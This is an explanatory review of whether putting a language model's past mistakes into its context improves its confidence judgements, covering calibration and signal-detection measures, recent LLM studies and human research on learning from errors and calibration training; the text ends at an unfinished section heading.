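# Does showing language models their own mistakes improve or distort their self-monitoring?

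## The question and how self-monitoring is measured

Large language models are computer programs that write text, and most people know them as chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. They make mistakes, often in the same confident tone as their correct answers. Self-monitoring is the ability to judge how likely one's own answer is to be right and to notice when it is wrong. People develop this ability partly by hearing about their past errors. Anyone can also show a model its errors by putting them into the conversation, and the question is whether this improves the model's self-monitoring or distorts it in some new way.

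Suppose a model answers ten geography questions and gets four wrong. A researcher shows it the four wrong answers alongside the correct ones, asks an eleventh question, and asks how likely the new answer is to be right. The model might have given 90% before the corrections, and now it gives 60%. That matches its score on the first ten questions, but it might now give 60% for every question, easy or hard. It might also get the eleventh question wrong because the text before it contains so many wrong answers, or abandon a correct answer because the conversation has turned critical.

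The research contains three competing views of what happens when a language model is shown its own mistakes. The first is that corrected mistakes teach the model something about the task or about its own reliability. The second is that the model repeats the mistakes it sees, because it continues whatever text it is given. The third is that the model gives in to criticism, whether or not the criticism is valid.

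### What the model sees and what may change

Confrontation means placing in a model's context an error presented as its own. (The context is all the text the model reads before it writes, including earlier turns of the conversation.) This can take several forms. Suppose the model has answered that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The researcher can leave that answer without comment, as an uncorrected error. Telling the model that the answer is wrong reveals the right answer if the question had two options, but rules out only one city if the question was open. Supplying "Canberra" makes the case a corrected error. An explanation, such as that a country's largest city is often not its capital, could also help the model with questions about the capitals of Turkey and Brazil. A bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" carries no information about whether the answer is right if the researcher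 uses it after right and wrong answers alike.

Most experiments don't fit neatly into one of these descriptions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming jobs in a row, with a dollar to gain for success and a dollar to lose for failure. The code for each job a model accepted stayed in the context, with a note of whether it had worked, so the model saw its failures mixed in with its successes but was not shown correct solutions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, told a model that another model of known accuracy had picked the opposite option. The other model did not exist, so they could set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100% and control how much weight its objection deserved. The prompt in *REHEARSE*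 (2025) contains a history of scores for how well the model's earlier confidence matched its accuracy, which is feedback on the self-monitoring itself. Experiments also differ in whether the model made the error or someone wrote it into the model's turn.

Studies differ just as much in what they do after showing the model its mistakes. The researcher may ask the same question again or a new one, and may measure accuracy, confidence, how well the model finds errors in a piece of work, or the style of its answers. One of these measures can't substitute for another, because a model can, for example, start to apologise and hedge without changing the confidence percentages it reports.

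### How earlier text changes a later answer

Confrontation leaves the model itself untouched. A model's behaviour rests on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set during training and that normally stay fixed while people use it. The model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product with one factor for each token:

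$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer in order. The four corrected errors are part of $x$. Every factor depends on $x$, so every probability can shift, including those of the digits in "60%". If the researcher deletes the errors or opens a new conversation, the shift disappears. The formula does not favour any of the three views, because it allows "Canberra" to make later right answers more likely and "Sydney" to make later wrong answers more likely.

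The text before an answer can strongly affect the probability a model assigns to it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the words before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. The answers had an average per-token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt the models had originally answered, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

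Comparing a model that sees its errors with one that sees nothing proves little, because almost any added text may change the results. A better control adds an unrelated exchange of the same length. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) used this control in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, a study of models that check mathematical work.

### Calibration and discrimination

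A model is calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

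$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

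For both, lower is better.

Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Uninformative confidence scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

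Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 60 are right. It assigns 90% confidence to 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and 70% to the rest. Its average confidence is 82%, so it is overconfident by 22 points. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The right answer has higher confidence with probability 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, and the two tie with probability 1/2, which adds 1/4, so AUROC is 0.58. Subtracting 22 points from every confidence lowers the average to 60% and removes the overconfidence, but AUROC stays at 0.58 because the order of the answers doesn't change. If the model instead assigned 68% to 50 right and 10 wrong answers and 48% to the rest, its average confidence would also be 60%, but AUROC would be 0.79.

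| Confidence on 100 answers, 60 of them right | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 40 right and 20 wrong, 70% on the rest | 22 points | 0.220 | 0.282 | 0.58 |
| The same, minus 22 points everywhere | 0 | 0.016 | 0.234 | 0.58 |
| 68% on 50 right and 10 wrong, 48% on the rest | 0 | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.79 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The last row is worrying for the opening case because a model that has just seen four errors in ten could give every answer 60% confidence. Compared with the first row, its overconfidence and ECE would fall to zero and even its Brier score would improve, but its confidence would no longer show which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note more generally that predicting the overall accuracy pushes ECE towards zero.

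The third row, by contrast, has a poor ECE but zero overconfidence, because the model is underconfident on its better answers and overconfident on its worse ones, and the two cancel in the average. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so Kumaran and colleagues use a signed version when they want to tell overconfidence from underconfidence. The third row still has the best Brier score. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain why in *How to measure metacognition*, a review of how psychologists measure people's judgement of their own performance. The Brier score adds a penalty for miscalibration and subtracts a reward, called resolution, for sorting answers into groups of different accuracy. Resolution is 0.007 in the first two rows and 0.082 in the third.

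Measurements of real models show the same separation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the ECE of confidence stated in words was between 0.16 and 0.27 across four models. A correction that remapped the stated values without reversing their order cut it to between 0.005 and 0.032. Discrimination stayed weak, with AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the study's other confidence measure. Poor calibration of this kind is easy to correct without showing the model anything. Better discrimination would be a more interesting result of showing a model its mistakes, but it would be harder to achieve.

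AUROC tends to rise with task performance even if the monitoring is no better, which matters whenever corrections also change how many answers are right. Fleming and Lau give the limiting case of someone who guesses at random between two options and cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones, because the right ones are right only by chance. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large sets of human data and found that many of them depend strongly on task performance. If a model answers more questions correctly after seeing corrections and its AUROC also rises, the rise in AUROC may be a by-product of the improved accuracy.

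### Confidence in words and in token probabilities

All these measures need a confidence figure. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage, or they can compute the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, usually as a geometric mean so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. The two figures can differ, and users and other software mostly see only the model's written output.

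Studies comparing stated confidence with token probability have reached opposite conclusions, and Kim and Kang found one reason. Across 20 pairings of model and question set, they kept the answers, stated confidence and marking the same, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring token probability. When that text was the question alone, stated confidence ranked answers better on average, with an AUROC of 0.702 against 0.568. When it was the prompt that had produced the answers, token probability did better, with an AUROC of 0.757. The measure with the higher AUROC clearly changed in 8 of the 20 pairings. Most of the change in token probability's AUROC came from the wording of the instruction. Adding past mistakes to a prompt also changes the text before the answer, so an experiment that measures confidence from token probability has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

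Stated confidence is a coarse measure. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), the five most common values made up 92% of the percentages the models gave. When most answers share a few values, many comparisons between a right and a wrong answer end in a tie, and a small change in the model's underlying estimate may not change the percentage it states. In the same paper, averaging over the probabilities of the digits the model might have written gives finer values and reduces the share of the five most common from 92% to 1%, but raises AUROC by only 0.9 percentage points.

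### Confidence before and after answering

Researchers can ask a model for its confidence before it attempts a question or after it has answered. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the first as an estimate of whether the model will solve the question, and the second as an estimate of whether the particular answer it gave is right. A record of past failures bears most directly on the first estimate, since it shows how often the model succeeds at similar questions. The model can catch a specific mistake only once it has an answer to check.

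*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared seven models' confidence estimates before and after answering factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each model was told to estimate its chance of success without solving the problem, then answered, then estimated again. The second estimate was usually better, most clearly in mathematics. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECE on mathematical problems fell from 0.19 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.79. On logic questions, however, the same model's ECE improved from 0.34 to 0.27 while its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Barkan and colleagues also point to two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

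Kale also trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. On factual questions, with the answer already written, the probes beat stated confidence by 0.17 in ECE and 0.10 in AUROC. The five open models Kale could probe therefore held more information about their own reliability than their stated confidence conveyed. Confrontation could improve what a model reports about its reliability without teaching it any new fact, but the probe results don't show that it does.

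A model that reasons at length before replying can solve a short problem in its hidden reasoning, so what looks like a forecast may be a judgment made after the attempt. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero in their single-step tasks.

### Catching errors and the threshold for reporting them

Two rates describe how well a model judges whether work contains an error. The hit rate is the share of faulty pieces it reports as faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct pieces it reports as faulty. A change in either rate alone is ambiguous. Fewer false alarms may mean that the model has become better at telling correct work from faulty work, or only that it reports fewer pieces as faulty, whether or not they are.

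Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions on uncertain evidence, separates these possibilities. It treats each piece of work as producing some amount of suspicion in the checker, more on average for faulty work than for correct work, with overlap between the two. The checker reports an error when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages, and the criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the formulae for such measures; the ones used here are

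$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})\bigr].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so $z(0.50)$ is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Proportions under one half give negative values.

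Suppose a checker's hit rate falls from 0.90 to 0.85 after some confrontation, and its false-alarm rate falls from 0.20 to 0.14. Before the confrontation, $z(0.90)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.20)$ is −0.84, so $d'$ is 2.12 and $c$ is −0.22. Afterwards, the $z$ values are 1.04 and −1.08, so $d'$ is still about 2.12 but $c$ has risen to +0.02. The checker has become more lenient but no better at distinguishing errors from correct work. Someone who looked only at false alarms would have reported an improvement. The usual terminology can mislead because, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri note, signal-detection usage calls a higher criterion "conservative", meaning slow to assert an error, which is lenient toward the work being checked.

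A user may still prefer the lenient checker. If 100 of 1,000 pieces of work are faulty, the original checker catches 90 errors and raises 180 false alarms, while the lenient one catches 85 and raises 126. The better choice depends on whether missing five more errors does more harm than raising 54 more false alarms.

The formula for $d'$ assumes that suspicion has the same spread for correct and faulty work. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone can change the measured $d'$. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the corresponding assumption for models answering factual questions, with the probability of the answer as the evidence, and it failed in all 42 combinations of model, question set and sampling setting. Cacioli therefore uses a variant, $d_a$, that allows for unequal spreads. In one comparison, Mistral-7B-Instruct has a higher $d_a$ than Llama-3-8B-Instruct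 (1.97 against 1.39), while Llama has the better ECE. But Llama also has the higher AUROC (0.77 against 0.71), so the two measures of discrimination rank the models differently. Cacioli warns that the $d_a$ estimate for Mistral depends heavily on how the data are binned.

The other caution is that $d'$ is less precise than $c$ when a researcher estimates hits and false alarms from separate sets of work. Its standard error is exactly twice as large, because the formula for $c$ halves the two $z$ values and the formula for $d'$ does not. An experiment can therefore detect a shift in the threshold but miss a gain in sensitivity of the same size.

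## When mistakes followed by corrections help people learn

Most of the recent experiments suggest that healthy adults who make an error and promptly see the right answer often remember that answer better than adults who only study it. For much of the twentieth century, though, influential psychologists advised teachers to prevent mistakes, an approach called errorless learning. B. F. Skinner and others thought that producing a wrong answer strengthens it, so a learner should see the right answer before having a chance to get it wrong. Some evidence supported this concern. *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study* (Hays, Kornell and Bjork, 2012) cites a 1965 experiment in which people who gave a wrong answer on one test tended to give it again on later ones.

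We would expect this pattern in language models if they learned from their mistakes as people do. But the experiments measure whether people later give the right answer, and someone can learn the right answer to one question without getting better at judging which of their other answers are wrong.

### Guessing before seeing the answer

The basic experiment uses pairs of loosely related words, such as "frog" and "pond". On some trials the learner sees only "frog" and has eight seconds to guess its partner, then sees the full pair for five seconds. On others the learner sees the full pair for all thirteen seconds. Later the learner sees "frog" again and has to recall "pond". The researchers choose pairs whose second word only about 5% of people would guess from the first, so nearly every guess is wrong ("toad", for example). They exclude the few correct guesses from the analysis.

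Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, found that people recalled a word pair better if they guessed wrongly before seeing it than if they only studied it. The advantage was about 10%, according to Scientific American's *The Pluses of Getting It Wrong*, and it was still there a day or more later. They also asked invented trivia questions, mixed in with real ones so that people would try to answer. One asked which peace treaty ended the Calumet War, a war that never happened, so nobody could know the "correct" answer, the Harris Treaty. People who guessed remembered the answer better than people who saw it for the same amount of time without guessing. The two groups did equally well when those who didn't guess had more than twice as long with the answer.

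A question can also help by telling the learner what to look for. To control for this, Richland, Kornell and Kao (2009), in *The pretesting effect*, asked some people questions about an essay on vision before they read it, and gave others extra time to read it with the tested ideas in italics or bold. Scientific American puts the advantage of the early questions at around 10% here too. In one experiment, a third group memorised the questions without being asked to answer them. They did better than people who never saw the questions but worse than those who had tried to answer them, so trying to answer seems to help in itself.

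The effect has replicated fairly well. In *Testing before learning*, Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia (2025) gave 93 Spanish students 108 word pairs. Students who guessed first, saw the answer and then studied the list recalled 63% of the pairs, while those who went through the list twice, copying the answers, recalled 53%. Unlike Kornell and colleagues, they kept lucky guesses in the analysis, but these were only about 5% of all guesses and probably account for no more than two or three of the ten points. In a second experiment, every group had another round of study and the gap was similar (72% against 62%), but it did not pass the stricter statistical threshold used to account for multiple comparisons. In a third experiment, with 47 adults whose average age was about 67, recall was 60% after guessing and 49% after copying.

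Whether the test came before or after study made little difference. In the first experiment, students who studied the list and then took a test with corrections recalled 66%, not clearly different from the 63% for those who guessed first. Any special benefit of being wrong is therefore hard to separate from the well-known benefit of being tested.

### What happens without a correction

"Toad" is a good word to associate with "frog", and is wrong only because the experimenter had "pond" in mind. A mistake about something a person has seen is more realistic. In *Can we learn from errors?*, Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2022) produced such mistakes with sentences that invite a false inference. After reading that a baby stayed awake all night, many people later remember reading that the baby cried all night.

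In the first experiment, 120 students read thirty of these sentences. Half of the students then filled in the missing words from memory ("The baby ____ all night"), and they wrote the false inference more than 60% of the time. The others read completed sentences that they believed were another person's answers, and half of those answers were wrong. Within each group, some students saw the original sentence again immediately after each item, while others did arithmetic instead. Everyone then took a final test.

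The second experiment, with another 120 people, removed a difference between the groups by having both see the same errors in the same proportion. One group judged whether each sentence matched what they had read earlier. Each member of the other group read the same sentences along with the judgments of someone in the first group. The table shows how many of the errors people corrected on the final test.

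| What people did before the correction | Errors put right, with correction | Errors put right, without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the sentence themselves | 95% | 5% |
| Read a supposed answer from someone else | 63% | 19% |
| Judged the sentence themselves | 67% | 9% |
| Read someone else's judgment | 52% | 19% |

The correction made the largest difference in every row. It also helped more when people had made the error themselves, which fits the guessing experiments. Without a correction, people were less likely to recover from their own errors than from errors they had only read. When they recalled a false memory, they were practicing recalling it, and in the uncorrected condition no one told them that anything was wrong.

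These results may overstate how much the correction helped, because it repeated a sentence people had already read once and the final test came only minutes later. In the first experiment, people who read someone else's errors also had a harder task, because the original sentences, errors and corrections had all appeared on the same screen and were easy to mix up. The advantage for one's own errors was smaller in the second experiment, which controlled for more of these differences.

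### Related errors and memory for the correction

Some wrong guesses don help people learn, even when they are corrected. In *Making related errors facilitates learning, but learners do not know it*, Huelser and Metcalfe (2012) tested people on pairs of related words and pairs of unrelated words. Some people studied each pair for five or ten seconds, while others spent five seconds producing a wrong guess before they saw the answer. Guessing wrong first improved recall when the two words were related, but made no difference when they were unrelated and the guess therefore had no connection with the answer.

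One explanation is that the error later helps people recall the correct answer. Trying to guess the word that goes with "frog" brings ponds, toads and lily pads to mind, so when "pond" appears, people easily link it to what they are already thinking about. Later, remembering "toad" can lead them back to "pond". If this were the whole explanation, an error that led away from the correct answer should not help.

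In *Learning from errors is attributable to episodic recollection rather than semantic mediation*, Metcalfe and Huelser tested why errors help people learn, using words with two meanings. For example, "palm" suggests "hand" when it follows "wrist", but a plant when it follows "tree". Errors people made after seeing "tree" still helped them learn the answer "hand", provided that they remembered the error as well as the answer. Metcalfe and Huelser concluded that errors help because people remember making the error and being corrected. If so, teaching that spends time on errors should work well, and Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) found that students learned more from interactive discussion of their errors and the reasons for them than from teaching aimed at the correct solution.

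This explanation also accounts for an important exception. In 1994 Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson taught words to people with severe amnesia by giving them the first letters. In one condition the patients guessed before hearing the right word, and in the other they heard it at once and wrote it down. They learned much better without guessing. A person with amnesia cannot recollect being corrected, but saying a wrong word still makes it come to mind more easily the next time.

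Ordinary ageing does not seem to weaken memory enough to make people repeat more of their errors. Mera and colleagues expected older participants to repeat a larger proportion of their earlier errors than students did, but the proportions were about the same. The result for amnesia doesn't transfer directly to language models, because a model with a corrected error in its context has access to the correction whenever it answers.

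### How long the answer can wait

Hays and colleagues varied the delay between a wrong guess and the correct answer. Seventy students learned sixty word pairs. For half the pairs, they guessed and then saw the answer, and for the other half, they saw the full pair twice. The guess and the answer, or the two viewings, came either one right after the other or about nine and a half minutes apart.

Guessing produced better recall than seeing the pair twice when the answer came immediately, but worse recall when the answer was delayed. In a second experiment, guessing and then seeing the answer after a delay was no better than seeing the pair once without guessing.

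The wrong guesses were part of the problem. On the final test, people gave their own earlier wrong answer at a rate of 0.40, compared with 0.09 for the word most commonly associated with the cue. A third experiment reversed the question, so that people saw "pond" and had to answer "frog". "Toad" no longer competed with the answer, and the failed guess helped even when the correct answer had come late. People had also learned something from the guess in the earlier experiments, but their wrong answer interfered when they tried to use what they had learned.

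Earlier errors were less of a problem in experiments by Mera and colleagues, where participants studied the list again after guessing. Between 20% and 26% of the wrong answers on the final tests repeated an error from the learning phase. For students who guessed first in the first experiment, these repeated errors made up roughly 8% of all answers.

The delay before the final test is separate from the delay before the correction. Kliegl, Bartl and Bäuml (2022), in *The Pretesting Effect Comes to Full Fruition After Prolonged Retention Interval*, tested people's memory at various times after they had studied the answers, and found that guessing helped most after a long delay. The experiments with immediate final tests may therefore understate the benefit.

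### Confident errors

In a 2001 study by Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe, people answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer and saw the right answer when they were wrong. On a later test of the same questions, they were more likely to correct errors they had been confident about than errors they had been less sure of. Butterfield and Metcalfe called this the hypercorrection effect. It is surprising because confident errors seem like they should be the hardest to correct. Maraver and colleagues report that Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh later found the same effect for false memories of the "baby cried" kind.

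Surprise is one possible cause. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia is surprised to read "Canberra" and pays more attention to it than someone who was only guessing. In 2006 Butterfield and Metcalfe played faint tones while people read corrections. People missed more tones when the correction contradicted a confident answer, as expected if the correction had taken up their attention. Maraver and colleagues also cite evidence that people remember feedback better when they learn that a guess was right, which is also surprising but involves no error.

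The rival explanation is prior knowledge. People tend to be confident about subjects they know well, and someone who knows a lot about Australia has probably heard of Canberra, so they have less to learn from the correction than someone who hasn't. A 2011 study by Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn supports this. It found that people who had not yet been told the right answer were more likely to find it on a second attempt, or with a hint, if they had been confident in their error. In 2014 Danielle Sitzman and colleagues found that prior knowledge was a better predictor than confidence of which errors people would correct.

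Surprise and prior knowledge can both contribute to hypercorrection. If surprise is the main cause, confident errors should be good material for teaching in any subject. But if people correct these errors easily because they nearly knew the answer already, pointing out a confident error in an unfamiliar subject should have no special benefit. The evidence for prior knowledge is strong enough that researchers cannot use hypercorrection to measure how much people learn from the surprise of being wrong.

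Corrections of confident errors can also wear off. In 2011, Butler, Fazio and Marsh asked people science questions, collected confidence ratings and supplied the right answers. Half of the participants answered the questions again immediately, and the other half did so a week later. Hypercorrection appeared on both tests, but people corrected fewer errors overall after a week. When they failed to correct an error on the later test, they were more likely to repeat their original wrong answer if they had been confident in it.

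These findings are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose people make 100 confident errors and 100 hesitant ones, and a week later they correct 70 of the confident errors and 50 of the hesitant ones. Of the 30 confident errors they still get wrong, 18 (60%) repeat the original answer, compared with 15 of the 50 hesitant ones (30%). People correct more of their confident errors, but when they forget a correction, they are more likely to return to their original answer if they were confident in it. The correction seems to add a new answer without erasing the old one, which also fits the way "toad" kept coming back in the experiments by Hays and colleagues.

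### What learners believe about errors

People do not notice that errors help them. Huelser and Metcalfe's participants were unaware that making errors had improved their memory, even right after the task in which it did.

After the final test, Mera and colleagues asked people whether getting answers right or making errors was more effective for their learning, on a scale from 0 (correct answers) to 100 (errors). In the first experiment, students who had only copied the answers gave an average rating of 64, while those who had guessed first, and had benefited from it, gave 48. Learning from mistakes did not make people value them more, perhaps because making roughly a hundred errors in a row is discouraging. Among older adults, ratings did not clearly differ between the two groups.

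The same students also estimated their scores on the final test. Those who had copied the answers estimated 47% and scored 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who had guessed first estimated 40% and scored 63%, so they had learned more but underestimated their scores by 23 points. Tested learners in the other two experiments made similar underestimates. Because people gave only one estimate for the whole test, these results don't show how well they could tell which of their answers were right.

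## How feedback changes people's judgement of their own accuracy

The underestimates by students in Mera and colleagues' study suggest that learning an answer is separate from learning how far to trust oneself, so feedback can improve one without changing the other.

It matters whether feedback is about a person's answers or their confidence. Suppose a student answers 200 quiz questions and says how likely each answer is to be right. With outcome feedback, the student learns which answers were right. With confidence feedback, the student learns how well the probabilities matched the results, for example that only 70% of the answers given at 90% confidence were right. A teacher can also teach the subject without giving either kind of feedback. Psychologists have used the term "performance feedback" for both kinds, which makes their papers easy to misread.

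### Training people to be calibrated

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. After each session, people received a graph of their accuracy at each level of confidence, along with scores for calibration and overconfidence, and discussed these with a researcher for five to ten minutes (Stone and Opel, 2000, *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*).

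Calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. People who improve this quickly have probably learned something simple, such as to say "100%" less often. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training.

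The follow-up study *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) gives a better idea of what people had learned. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 new or long-forgotten questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants, to 12 untrained people and to 15 of the people they had trained three months to a year earlier. The trained group had practised judging their own accuracy without ever being told the right answer to any question.

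The trained and untrained groups got similar shares of answers right (67% and 68%), but the trained group was better calibrated. The average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.0055 for the trained group and 0.0118 for the untrained group, or typical gaps of about 7 and 11 percentage points. Untrained people claimed to be certain of 22% of their answers and were right about 85% of those, while trained people claimed certainty for only 10% and were right about 96% of them.

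Trained people were no better, however, at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the question. To measure this without relying on people's own results, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff called a question easy if the two quantities to be compared were far apart, and hard if they were close. They then divided the difference in average confidence between easy and hard questions by the difference in accuracy:

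$$\text{sensitivity to difficulty} = \frac{\text{conf}_{\text{easy}} - \text{conf}_{\text{hard}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{easy}} - \text{acc}_{\text{hard}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 is ideal, and someone who gives the same confidence to everything scores 0. Participants got about 81% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones right, so their confidence should have differed by about 24 points. The average ratio was 0.37 for untrained people and 0.30 for trained people, which means a typical trained person's confidence differed by only about 7 points between easy and hard questions.

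The difficulty of the follow-up test weakens the case that the trained group had learned to judge themselves better. People who don't adjust their confidence enough for difficulty are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, so they will look well calibrated on some test in between. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out that the follow-up test was about as hard for the trained group as their last training session. They may simply have learned the right average confidence for tests of that difficulty. The researchers had also asked only the trained group to be as well calibrated as possible.

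The follow-up also included eight experts who had read the research on overconfidence, among them Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. All eight were underconfident, by 7 points on average, and seem to have overcorrected for the overconfidence they had read about. They adjusted to difficulty better than the other groups, with a ratio of 0.60, but they also knew more of the answers, and nobody had tested them before they became experts.

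### Calibration and discrimination need different lessons

Stone and Opel tested confidence feedback and teaching on the same task. Eighty-four students who knew little about art looked at 100 slides of artworks and judged how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Some then saw a graph of their own calibration and got a few minutes of advice, mostly about avoiding extreme probabilities. Others heard a 30-minute lecture on how to recognise the periods, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

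The table gives the results before and after. Overconfidence is in percentage points. Discrimination is the resolution component of the Brier score, so higher is better.

| Group | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Discrimination, hard slides | Discrimination, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
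| Lecture on art | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Confidence feedback reduced overconfidence by 8 points on hard slides and 6 on easy ones. The students seem to have lowered their confidence by a similar amount on both, although they had much less reason to do so on the easy slides, where they ended up slightly underconfident. They did not get better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

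The half-hour art history lecture had the opposite effect. Students got better at dating art but worse at judging how often they were right. On hard slides, accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, and discrimination improved clearly more than in the control group. On easy slides, the control group improved too, and the difference was not clear. But students' confidence rose at least as much as their accuracy. On easy slides, accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, while average confidence rose from about 78% to 92%.

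Discrimination in this experiment means distinguishing works of the later period from works of the earlier one. It partly measures knowledge of art, so it is unsurprising that a lecture on art improved it. The students who studied their own calibration graphs got no better at it, which is still informative.

Learning about a subject can also improve calibration without any change in self-judgement. Stone and Opel cite a 1977 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people tried to tell European handwriting from American. People who had first studied samples got 71% right, compared with 51% for those who had not, and were better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the better calibration to the task having become easier. Someone who always reports 75% confidence becomes less overconfident with each extra right answer, until they get 75% right.

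One earlier experiment seems to contradict the general pattern. In 1988 Gregory Sharp and colleagues found that confidence feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel suspect that the feedback led people to use a greater number of different values on the probability scale, which raises the resolution score even if they are no better at telling the cases apart.

### Hearing only whether the answer was right

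Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested outcome feedback on a much larger scale, with 518 adults across two experiments. The task tested perception rather than factual knowledge. About half the participants were told after every trial whether they had been right, and the rest got no feedback.

Haddara and Rahnev found that, even after seven days of training, feedback did not improve people's performance on the task or their metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well their confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Feedback did make their confidence better calibrated, and it reduced response bias, the tendency to favour one response regardless of the evidence. In signal detection terms, people moved their thresholds. Haddara and Rahnev concluded that people use feedback to adjust their strategy, and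 that it does not directly reinforce better performance.

Perceptual tasks are a poor setting for outcome feedback, because finding out that they misjudged one faint pattern doesn't help people much with the next. In a subject such as geography, people can learn something from an error that applies to other questions, so the result may not hold there.

Outcome feedback does not always improve calibration either. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), Benson and Önkal asked people to make 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions, with feedback before each of the last three. Feedback on calibration improved calibration in one step rather than gradually, much as in the 1980 training. Knowing only the outcomes had very little effect. Participants who received feedback on their discrimination did not improve on any measure.

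Outcomes may have had so little effect because a single result is weak evidence about calibration. A person who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten, so one wrong answer doesn't show that 90% was too high. Even over 20 answers given at 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated person will make four or more errors about 13% of the time. To learn from outcomes alone, people have to remember many results and the confidence they gave each time, then compare the two, whereas a calibration graph shows them the comparison.

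Outcome feedback may even distract people from judging their own accuracy. *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback* (2018) reports that, with practice, people became better at knowing how accurate their memory was, but were worse at it in the sessions with feedback. Perhaps they concentrated on raising their scores and put less effort into rating themselves.

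Evidence from classrooms is mixed too. *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback* (2021) found that students in an introductory biology course remained poor judges of their performance despite feedback on practice tests. It also cites a research methods course in which graduate students who took practice tests predicted their exam results less accurately than those who did not.

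### When people remember their failures too well

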